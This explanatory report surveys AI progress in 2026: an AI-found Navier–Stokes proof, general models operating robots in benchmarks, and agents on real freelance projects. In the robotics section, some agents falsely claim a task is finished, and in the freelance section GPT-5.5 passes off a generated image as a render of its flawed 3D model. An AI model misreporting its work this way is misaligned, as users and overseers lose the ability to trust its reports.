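James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, told NPR that mathematicians had so far found it very hard to get any "human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans". It does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, or show how an idea in one place is used in another. Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

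Their complaint is about usefulness as well as style, because mathematicians can reuse a proof's tools only if they understand how those tools work. Buckmaster hoped that a solution would bring "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids", which could lead to better models of turbulence.

Haste is partly to blame for the poor writing. Buckmaster calls OpenAI's paper "terribly written" but says his own AI-assisted results were also "rushed out", though he thinks their introduction contains the key ideas. Gómez-Serrano believes OpenAI's proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. In late September the company set up an advisory group of mathematicians, including Hairer, to help review and explain its results. The group will not advise the company on how fast to pursue new results.

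*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a preprint on a related equation, is an example of slower work with AI. The researchers used Claude to identify the key elements of an earlier proof, and left the delicate tracking of constants to Claude and Codex. Claude's first version of the new result was overly complicated. The researchers simplified it with their own ideas, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

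Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, thinks the critics are missing the main news. "AI has solved a Millennium [Prize] Problem," he said in Heidelberg, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, and he thought this had not taught people as much about AI's abilities as it should have. Tsimerman joined OpenAI in July, so he has an interest in the matter, but his point is fair, because how much people have learned from a proof is poor evidence of how hard it was to find.

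### Is a proof that nobody understands new knowledge?

Mathematicians now know that statement C is true, in the ordinary sense of "know". They have better grounds for believing it than for believing many results whose long proofs only a few referees have read. They can also use the fact, for example by no longer trying to prove that a smooth force always produces a smooth flow.

Knowing only that the result is true is more useful for the Riemann hypothesis than for Navier–Stokes. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof establishes them all. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he admits he does not understand all the arguments himself.

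But we can know that something is true without knowing why. Anyone who follows the proof about even numbers can see that the sum of two odd numbers is also even, because (2k + 1) + (2m + 1) = 2(k + m + 1). Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the first theorem would have to prove the second from scratch. Likewise, a mathematician who understood OpenAI's proof could say what goes wrong with the vortex when the force is removed, or whether the same trick works in other equations.

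Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, too many to check by hand. But people understood the strategy, because Appel and Haken had devised it. With the Navier–Stokes proof, people know the general idea of the vortex but still have to work out much of the reasoning.

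OpenAI's agents have established a new mathematical fact, but their proof has so far added little understanding. The Clay Institute says it chose the Millennium Problems partly to "deepen our human understanding", and it hopes the new proof will do so once people have analysed it. That could happen fairly soon, because the whole argument is public and language models can help explain it.

### How unusual the result is

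Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the Navier–Stokes proof by far the most important an AI model has found, if it holds up. That makes it a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. OpenAI tried six Millennium Problems and reported a solution to one, but it took agents away from the other five after the Euler result, so the attempts were too unequal to yield a success rate.

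The hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős make a better test because of their number. Some are very deep, while others are open mainly because few people have tried them. Google DeepMind has reported solutions to nine, and Live Science says that AI systems contributed substantially to dozens in a single year. These counts show that the Navier–Stokes proof was not an isolated success, but they leave out the failures and the cost. To account for these, the research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath Erdős, which gives models a fixed budget for open problems, so a developer cannot improve a model's result just by adding another 9,900 agents to the problem that looks most promising.

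In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all, so for most of them, a computer check may be the only careful check for a long time. This makes the Lean proofs even more important here than they were for the Navier–Stokes paper, which hundreds of experts had a reason to study.

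### A preprint that no program can check

In November 2026 Chandrasekaran released a preprint, written with GPT-6 Astra, on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Researchers can't settle questions in this field with Lean or laboratory experiments.

Lean could check a calculation in this field if somebody first wrote out all the definitions. But physicists do not agree on which equations to start from, and a flawless calculation from the wrong ones would not describe our universe. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong only at energies roughly a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle collider.

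Physicists can partly check a theory of quantum gravity by testing whether it reproduces Einstein's equations for large objects and Newton's law for slow objects in weak gravity. Failing either test would rule the theory out, but many different theories can pass both. Physicists also have to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and each step follows.

GPT-6 Astra also translated OpenAI's proof into Lean, which rejected every step that did not follow, so its mistakes could not end up in the finished translation. Chandrasekaran and other physicists have to find GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in the preprint themselves. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a false step in the preprint could go unnoticed for years.

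## General models operating robots

Factory robots have repeated fixed movements for decades. It is much harder to build a robot that follows a new instruction, such as "put the block in the bowl", in a scene nobody has arranged for it.

General language models can now operate robots in simulation, often by writing control programs. One agent succeeded in 99% of trials on short tabletop tasks but only 28% of trials on unfamiliar kitchen chores with several steps. In a broader test that included walking, driving and flying, the best model completed 16 of 84 tasks. There is less evidence from real robots. In one study, a general model put objects into a bowl or a box in 114 of 120 trials, but these were easy tasks.

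### Learning from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. To teach one to put a block in a bowl, a person steers a robot arm through the task many times by remote control, while a computer records the images, the arm's position and each command. Developers usually start with a model that can already interpret images and text, and train it to predict the commands from the images and arm positions. When the robot is working, the model uses the latest camera images to produce a short burst of movement, without explicitly calculating where the block is, then repeats the process with new images.

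Many of these models, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and Nvidia's GR00T, learn their movements by flow matching, which Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) describe in *FlowEval*. Let A be a movement that the person made and ε a random number. Training mixes the two:

x = (1 − τ)A + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (the pure movement) to 1 (pure noise). The model learns to predict the difference ε − A from x, the images and the instruction. To act, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps. Suppose the person moved the gripper 4 centimetres towards the bowl, and the noise is −1. The difference is −5, so subtracting a tenth of it ten times takes the value from −1 to 4. A real movement has many such numbers for the arm's position, its angle and the opening of the gripper.

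Starting from noise helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators go round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted the average movement would knock the cup over. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left path and some to the right.

Models like these need a great many demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. Alibaba's Qwen team assembled about 38,100 hours of data for its own model, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). Only about a fifth of it came from real robots. Almost two thirds came from 1,933 hours of video of people using their hands, which the team converted into robot data. Software erased the hands from the video, drew robot arms in their place and calculated what the grippers should do. For example, it set the opening of the gripper to

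w = |thumb − (0.7 × index + 0.3 × middle)|

which is the distance from the tip of the thumb to a point between the tips of the index and middle fingers. The team repeated the conversion for 15 kinds of robot and got 24,808 hours of demonstrations that no robot had ever performed.

The extra data seem to help in unfamiliar scenes. When the team cluttered the table with other objects in one set of simulated tasks, the success rate fell from 72% to 25% for a version of the model trained without the extra data, and from 73% to 61% for the version trained with them. Switching to a different robot was harder. After the team adapted the model to one type of arm, it succeeded 24% of the time on three others, compared with 7.5% for π0.5.

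Small changes to a task can make a well-trained model fail. LIBERO-PRO alters simulated tabletop tasks by swapping the positions of objects or asking for a different task in a familiar scene. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks but scored 0.0% on the changed ones, according to figures collected in *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026). For *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the newer π0.5, which succeeded 98% of the time on the original tasks, 37% after the objects had moved and 23% when the task changed. Rewording the instruction made no difference. The model had probably learned where to reach in a familiar scene more than how to find an object.

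More demonstrations can fix this for a particular job. One version of GR00T completed 0.2% of trials on a set of kitchen tasks before training on demonstrations of them, and 42.1% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues consider this adaptation a normal part of putting a robot to work. Their method uses a few demonstrations to estimate how much a model will gain from more. They tested it with 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations per task. But with 500 demonstrations, 29% of the training runs for one version of GR00T collapsed, and the team excluded those runs from its analysis.

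### Writing a program instead

A robot-use agent is a general-purpose agent that operates a robot by calling its software or writing control programs. Chu and colleagues tested how little help such an agent needs. They gave Claude Code, running on the language model Claude Opus 5, a command line on the robot's computer. This gave it access to ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to read a robot's sensors and move its joints. It also had documentation, a description of the robot and six short example programs, but no demonstrations or practice.

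To put a block in a bowl, the agent works roughly like this:

1. It reads the description to find out which cameras, joints and gripper the robot has.
2. It saves a colour image and a depth image, which records how far away each point is.
3. It finds the block and the bowl in the image, and writes a program that converts their pixels into positions in metres.
4. It asks ROS 2 for the joint angles that put the gripper around the block, sends the movement and closes the gripper.
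5. It measures the gap between the gripper's fingers. If they have closed completely, they missed the block, and the agent takes a new image and tries again.
6. It moves the block over the bowl, lets go and takes another image to check the result.

The third step uses simple geometry. If a camera points straight down, an object at column u of the image and depth z is a distance

(u − u₀) × z / f

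to one side of the camera, where u₀ is the middle column and f describes the lens. In one of the agent's programs, u₀ was 320, f was 579 and the camera was at a height of 2 metres. A block at column 436 and a depth of 1.15 metres would be 0.23 metres to one side, at a height of 0.85 metres. This calculation works just as well after someone moves the block, which is why this approach copes better with changed positions.

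CaP-Bench compares agents with programs that human experts wrote, using seven short simulated tasks with 100 trials each. ASPIRE, the best earlier agent in the comparison, had built a library of skills by practising beforehand.

| Task | Human-written programs | ASPIRE | OpenRUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Stack cubes | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 99% | 100% |
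| Put a nut on a peg | 80% | 9% | 100% |
| Restack cubes | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift with two arms | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| Hand over an object | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Average | 82.6% | 81.0% | 99.0% |

The agent did not beat human engineers on equal terms. The engineers wrote one program for each task, while the agent wrote new code in every trial and could correct it after a failed grasp. The agent could also read a force sensor, which the documented interface for the human-written programs does not mention. An engineer who could watch each trial and rewrite the program would presumably do much better than 82.6%.

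On LIBERO-PRO, the agent succeeded in 87.0% of 800 trials, all of which changed either the positions or the task. The best earlier system reached 82.4% with a trained robot model, practice on the tasks and access to the benchmark's success check. The scoring was slightly lenient toward OpenRUA because a trial counted as a success if the scene met the goal at any moment, even if the agent then undid it.

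Chu and colleagues say that the agent spontaneously wrote measuring programs in 97% of trials on these two benchmarks, and programs that reacted to sensor readings in 50%. "Spontaneously" is too strong, because the documentation recommended computing coordinates and using sensor feedback, and one of the example programs converted pixels into positions. Still, the agent had to work out how to apply that advice to each task. In one trial it knocked over a ketchup bottle, measured how the bottle was lying, picked it up and stood it in the basket.

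Success also depends heavily on the model. On the longest LIBERO-PRO tasks, with the same tools, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 69%, Claude Opus 5 in 72.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 75%.

### Why kitchen chores are harder

The RoboCasa365 benchmark puts a robot on wheels in a simulated kitchen. OpenRUA succeeded in 61.1% of trials on tasks with a single basic action. On composite tasks, which combine several actions, it succeeded in 26.3% of trials when the task type appeared in the benchmark's training data and 28.1% when it did not. These two rates are close because the agent had not trained on any of the benchmark's demonstrations. Qwen-RobotManip, which learned from demonstrations, did better on basic actions in its makers' own test (68.6%) but worse on unseen composite tasks (14.9%).

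Much of the drop comes from errors accumulating across steps. If errors were independent, a robot that completes 61% of single actions would complete two in a row 37% of the time and three in a row 23% of the time. Composite tasks also give the robot more chances to disturb something it has already done.

Chu and colleagues classified 302 of the failures in the kitchen, including those on basic actions. In the largest group, 41%, the agent ran out of turns or time while dealing with behaviour that the documentation did not describe. For example, the robot's wheeled base moved when the arm pushed against something, and in one case a freezer door closed while the agent was fetching a second tray. A quarter of the failures were the agent's errors in perception, control or waiting, and 21% involved objects or forces beyond what the robot could manage.

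Most of the rest involved the scoring. Across all three benchmarks, the agent failed 14 trials because it pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres when the hidden rule required more than 140. A person who asked for an open drawer might have been satisfied. But these cases made up only 13% of the kitchen failures, so fairer scoring would not bring the composite tasks close to 99%.

### Walking, driving and flying

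Most robotics benchmarks test robot arms. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks for arms, legged robots, vehicles and drones. They tested five general models once on each task.

| Model | Fixed arms and hands | Arms on a mobile base | Walking and balance | Driving | Flight | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 38 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 19.0% |
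| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 38 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 15.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 38 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 4 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 38 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 38 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 4 | 1.2% |

Sixty-three of the tasks were not solved by any model. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to be strong evidence that Astra is better. Astra solved eight tasks that Opus did not, and Opus solved five that Astra did not. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The researchers had also used Astra's records to set some of the limits on tool calls. Opus reached one of these limits while stacking blocks, after placing the first block about as quickly as Astra.

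Some of the successes were on difficult control problems. GPT-6 Astra plugged in a charger. When the software rejected a movement that would have given the model a better camera view, the model lowered the robot's other arm and tried again. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated a controller for a drone with a load hanging from it and held the load steady for 2.15 seconds, just over the required two.

Many of the failures began with an ordinary mistake that the agent did not put right:

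- Kimi K3 knocked over a bottle that it was supposed to pour from. It kept trying to pick the bottle up with the left arm, switched to the right more than halfway through and ran out of steps.
- In a task that involved chopping vegetables, the same model used all 2,000 steps to look around and move the robot, and never began to chop.
- GPT-6 Astra had to keep a balanced pole close to a moving target. It finished only 2.45 centimetres away, but it had strayed too far earlier and corrected too late.
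- Kimi K3 announced that it had finished sweeping up some blocks when it had not. It spent the last 139 steps raising and lowering an empty arm.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped near a stove, decided that it had arrived, and told the robot to stand still for the last 105 steps.

The last two failures would be particularly annoying in a home, because the owner could not trust the robot's report that a job was finished. Yang and colleagues chose these cases to show how agents fail, so we cannot infer from them how common each kind of failure is.

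RobotWorld's low scores are compatible with OpenRUA's high ones because the test conditions were very different. OpenRUA let the agent write a program that read the sensors and adjusted the movement as it ran. In the RobotWorld tests, the models could write programs to analyse images, but they had to send each movement as a separate command and wait for the result, which is a serious handicap for balancing a pole. RobotWorld also has no reference solution for some tasks, so a few may be impossible under the rules.

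### Time stops while the model thinks

OpenRUA and RobotWorld are both simulations that pause the physics until the model sends its next command, so a falling object stops in mid-air.

This makes little difference beyond the waiting time for a block on a table, but it changes the problem for a humanoid robot playing table tennis. In RobotWorld, GPT-6 Astra's humanoid fell over after 3.58 seconds of simulated time, despite several corrections. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, the same model took an average of 8.7 seconds to answer one question about a robot's work. At that speed, a real robot would have fallen before the first answer arrived.

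Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, has suggested that agents could use fast controllers as tools. The model would decide what the robot should do, and a controller, which is a small program, would adjust the robot's balance many times a second without waiting for the model. This is reasonable for walking, because engineers already have good balance controllers. It helps less in unexpected situations that the controller cannot handle, such as a child running in front of the robot.

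Slow thinking is also expensive. At list prices, GPT-6 Astra's 84 attempts in RobotWorld cost about $9,900, or roughly $620 for each task it completed. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $220 per completed task. Paying a person to do a task such as closing a drawer would currently cost less, though the models' prices may fall quickly.

Simulated cameras and sensors also give cleaner data than real ones. Real depth cameras leave gaps in the image, and a bumped camera gives slightly wrong positions. Either problem could make an agent miss the block when it calculates where to put its gripper from a depth image. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this. They also acknowledge that a real robot would need separate safety limits, since some of the agent's programs would have driven the arm into the table.

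### Trials on real robots

Li and colleagues tried a similar approach on a real arm, an xArm6. In their system, MotorMind, a general model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next looks at camera images and proposes small movements, such as "move forward by 12.20mm", rather than writing control programs. While ordinary software carries out the movements, the model checks new images and can cancel the remaining ones. In one trial, the gripper went towards the white bowl instead of the blue cube. The check caught the mistake, and the robot picked up the cube.

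One of the instructions was "Put the blue cube in the white bowl". The robot succeeded in all ten trials, and in ten more in which a person moved or replaced things while it was working. The team repeated this with other objects and with a box. Each figure below is out of ten:

| Object | Into the bowl | Into the box | Bowl, with a person interfering | Box, with a person interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
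| Blue cube | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Corn | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Battery | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

When the instruction described the object indirectly, for example as "the food item", the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. The team had not trained the model on any of these tasks.

Ten successes in ten trials are limited evidence of reliability, since a robot that succeeds 75% of the time would succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The 114 successes in 120 trials are much better evidence of reliability on this kind of task. But the same system succeeded only 67% of the time on the original LIBERO-PRO tasks in simulation, so the real tasks were probably easier. It was also slow, averaging 223 seconds per simulated trial, compared with 6 seconds for the trained π0.5.

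A faster model would not necessarily help. On a set of questions about the best next movement, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered in about a quarter of a second but was right only 36% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra took about thirty times as long and was right 60% of the time. MotorMind can use the weaker model because it makes small movements and checks the result, so one bad choice rarely ruins the task.

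The Qwen team tested its vision-language-action model on four types of real robot. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* says the model ranked first among general-purpose entries in RoboChallenge, a real-robot competition, with a relative improvement of 20%. That figure does not show how often the robot succeeded, because the success rate could have risen from 10% to 12%, still too low for factory work, or from 75% to 90%.

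Working in a home or factory is also much harder for a robot than a tabletop trial, because the lighting changes and people leave things in the way. Companies can make it easier by training the robot for the place where it will work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Figure AI, Skild and Genesis AI build their training data for the settings where they deploy their robots, and Google has adapted its Gemini Robotics models to particular robots. Similarly, Molecule.one designed its chemistry laboratory around the machines.

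A robot that can do only one job in one building may satisfy a factory owner, but its success is weaker evidence about general AI, because it may depend on familiar surroundings as much as the models that failed on LIBERO-PRO did. A more informative test would be to send a robot to fifty homes that were not in its training data, give it the same chores in each, and count every attempt, including those in which a person had to step in.

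### Brooks's objection: robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, doubts that current training will make robots dexterous. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that people handle objects largely by touch, which a video of their hands does not record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Volunteers with numbed fingertips take several times as long to pick up a match and light it, even though they can still see it and move their fingers. Brooks also pointed out that machines learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare sound and pictures, and nobody has comparable experience with touch.

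The Qwen team's training data fit his description. The formula for the gripper's opening gives the same number whether a hand is holding an egg gently or squeezing a jar of the same width. One of the team's sources, with about 1,100 hours of recordings, included force measurements. But the team describes its prepared data as robot positions, actions, video and language, with no separate record of touch.

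Results on the nut task in CaP-Bench partly support Brooks. Three earlier agents without force readings succeeded in at most 9% of trials. Claude Opus 5 could read a force sensor and succeeded in all 100 trials. In one trial, it lowered the nut in seven short movements and checked the force after each. However, the earlier agents ran on older models. The human-written programs also succeeded 80% of the time, apparently without reading the force. So the lack of force readings was probably not the only reason the earlier agents failed.

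The same result also challenges Brooks's argument in another way, because nobody had trained Claude Opus 5 on recordings of touch for this task. The model read a number from a sensor and wrote a rule for using it, as an engineer would, and this was enough to fit a rigid nut over a rigid peg.

A rule like this may not be enough for a shirt button. The force sensor in a robot's wrist measures only the overall push, while a fingertip can feel where an object is pressing and whether it has begun to slip. In some of OpenRUA's failures, thin objects slipped out of the gripper while the arm was carrying them. In RobotWorld, GPT-6 Astra completed 6 of the 41 tasks that required careful contact, such as inserting, hanging or pouring, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 1. Those failures had several causes, so they are only weak evidence that limited touch sensing was the problem.

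Yang and colleagues note that Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, has raised a related doubt about whether picking things up and putting them down demonstrates dexterity at all. Two stiff fingers can move a cube, a piece of corn or a battery without much skill, so MotorMind's 114 successes hardly test Brooks's claim. The nut task, however, is evidence against the broader claim that robots can do no delicate contact work without a model trained on touch.

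Researchers could test the narrower claim by giving a robot hand with touch sensors tasks such as buttoning a shirt or lighting a match, and switching the sensors off in half of the trials. If a general model did much better with the sensors on, without any training on touch, the lack of sensors would have been the robots' main problem. If the sensors helped only after the model had trained on touch data, Brooks would also be right that the model needs that training.

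## Freelance projects and other whole jobs

It isn't always obvious whether a logo or a floor plan is good enough to pay for, so researchers who gave AI agents real freelance projects asked judges whether a reasonable client would accept the results. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best had reached 15.8%, partly because it had more time, money and software. Language models do much better when the job is a single document, and they can do very large programming jobs when existing tests show them what is broken.

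### Buying finished work from freelancers

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that professionals have already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, put it together. They advertised on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and recruited 358 people who specialised in the kinds of work they wanted. The freelancers sold them 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking, 207 of these remained. The team added 33 from other sources, mostly digital work found online and used with the makers' permission.

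Each project includes a written brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. The freelancers also reported how long each project took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633 (about $22 an hour), because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, music and data analysis. It leaves out physical work and jobs that require talking to clients or colleagues, such as tutoring and project management. It also leaves out work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

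Some of these choices make the test easier for AI, since an agent never has to find out what a vague client wants. But the team also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which lowers the scores. In the 2025 tests, agents were told not to ask questions, although a freelancer with an unclear brief normally would. A score of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of all freelance work, and it is hard to say whether the true figure is higher or lower.

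### A ring with a different stone

One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, a narrow oval with pointed ends. The client supplied a photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for a new 3D model of the ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how agents worked on such projects in 2026. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work. It could type commands or click on the screen, taking screenshots before and after each click. When it judged its work finished, a second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files and checked them against the brief. The first agent then revised the work until the second agent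 approved it or the money ran out.

Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the judges' standard was a professional's work, and the ring would not have been accepted as finished. The Center for AI Safety criticises the "low-effort rounded" design of its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone. The points of a marquise stone chip easily, so jewellers usually cover them with V-shaped prongs.

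### What counts as acceptable

The judges see the brief, the starting files, the freelancer's work and the agent's work. They give the agent's work one of three ratings:

1. It is worse than the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better than the freelancer's.

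The majority of three judges decides each project's rating. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. The best agent in October 2025 passed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, puts the number of judges at 40.

The team first tried a checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. So it instead asked judges to assess each work as a whole and to forgive small flaws if the freelancer's work had similar ones. Judges took about 11 minutes on average and could stop as soon as they found a fault that made the work unusable.

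Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that the judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team's other checks are better evidence. It re-examined every piece of work that judges had accepted, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 random comparisons and found no wrongful rejections. But finding no mistakes in 50 comparisons is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

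It would also help to know how often a second freelancer's work would pass. The original freelancer's work passes by definition, but another competent designer might fail some of these comparisons too, so 100% may be too high a bar for "as good as a human".

The team also measured success in money. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper work. Another measure, which the team calls autoflation, is the fall in the price of the whole set if clients always use the cheapest acceptable option:

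autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

Here H is the freelancer's price for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI that completes it, or infinity if none does. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. The total falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. The formula leaves out the money a real client would spend on failed attempts and the time they would spend finding out which attempts failed.

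### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the scores up to July 2026. The table shows a selection, with the October 2025 scores first:

| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
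| GPT-5.2 | Later | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Later | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Later | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Later | 15.8% | About 38 |

The first few agents differ by one or two projects, so their order means little. Claude Fable 5's lead is much clearer. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 12% to 21%.

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also gave its three newest entries better conditions. In 2025 no attempt cost more than $30, and the average was $2.34. The new limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose words cost more. Agents also got up to 24 hours per project and the critic described above. The fairest comparison is among GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which all had these advantages. The model clearly matters too, since Claude Fable 5 did almost twice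 as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

The July list predates GPT-6 Astra and the later versions of Claude Fable, and the best score today is probably higher.

At a 15.8% success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $950 if Claude Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project. That is more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost is lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, but it doesn't include the time people spend checking the work.

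### Why judges rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in about 400 evaluations from 2025. A piece of work could have more than one:

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files that contradict each other | 14.8% |

Some of these faults were obvious. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Agents did best on audio editing, logos, advertising images, written reports and interactive charts, where a model can produce the work by writing text or code, or by using an image or sound generator.

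Many faults survived because the agents could not check their own work. An agent can run a program it has written and read the error message, but it gets no such message when an animation looks clumsy. To check a building design, it has to open the design in the right program, rotate it and notice if a wall is in the wrong place.

In another 2026 project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made it with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted it, but a builder could not have used it.

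The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge from a frontier agent, and it wrongly accepted work like this. The Center had adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human judges had. But it was far too lenient with the newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people had accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

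The AI judge failed because judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. The critic that reviews drafts probably has the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved the results, but a critic that doesn't open the 3D model can't detect that the worker's picture is fake.

### How a model can do well on documents and badly on projects

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that uses single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nurse's care plan. An experienced professional and an AI each produce a version from the same request. Other professionals in that occupation compare the two versions without knowing who made each one. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

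OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of these comparisons. The same model scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares AI with professionals.

One explanation is that errors accumulate over the parts of a project, as they did in the robots' kitchen chores. If an agent has a 71% chance of getting each of ten parts right, and each part is independent of the others, it gets all ten right about 3% of the time. This would also explain why scores can rise so quickly, because increasing the chance for each part to 83% increases the success rate for the whole project to about 16%.

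Such an effect would fit with the findings of another study. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks. It found that AI has been improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Gradual improvement on the parts of a project can still look like a jump when people count only finished projects.

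The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stays flat, or even rises slightly, as the time a professional needed goes up. This is not what the arithmetic implies, since longer projects presumably have more parts and so should fail more often. Agents can finish some digital art or programming work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe a piece of music or play-test a video game, which a skilled person does quickly.

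The kind of work is therefore probably the main reason. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Most of these tasks mainly involve text, which language models handle best. The index has much more video, sound and 3D design.

Even on text, AI used to lose to experts mostly because it formatted its results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, and only secondarily because it got facts wrong, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. The article also points out that a professor who hands one task to AI still has the rest of the job to do.

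In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, and marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

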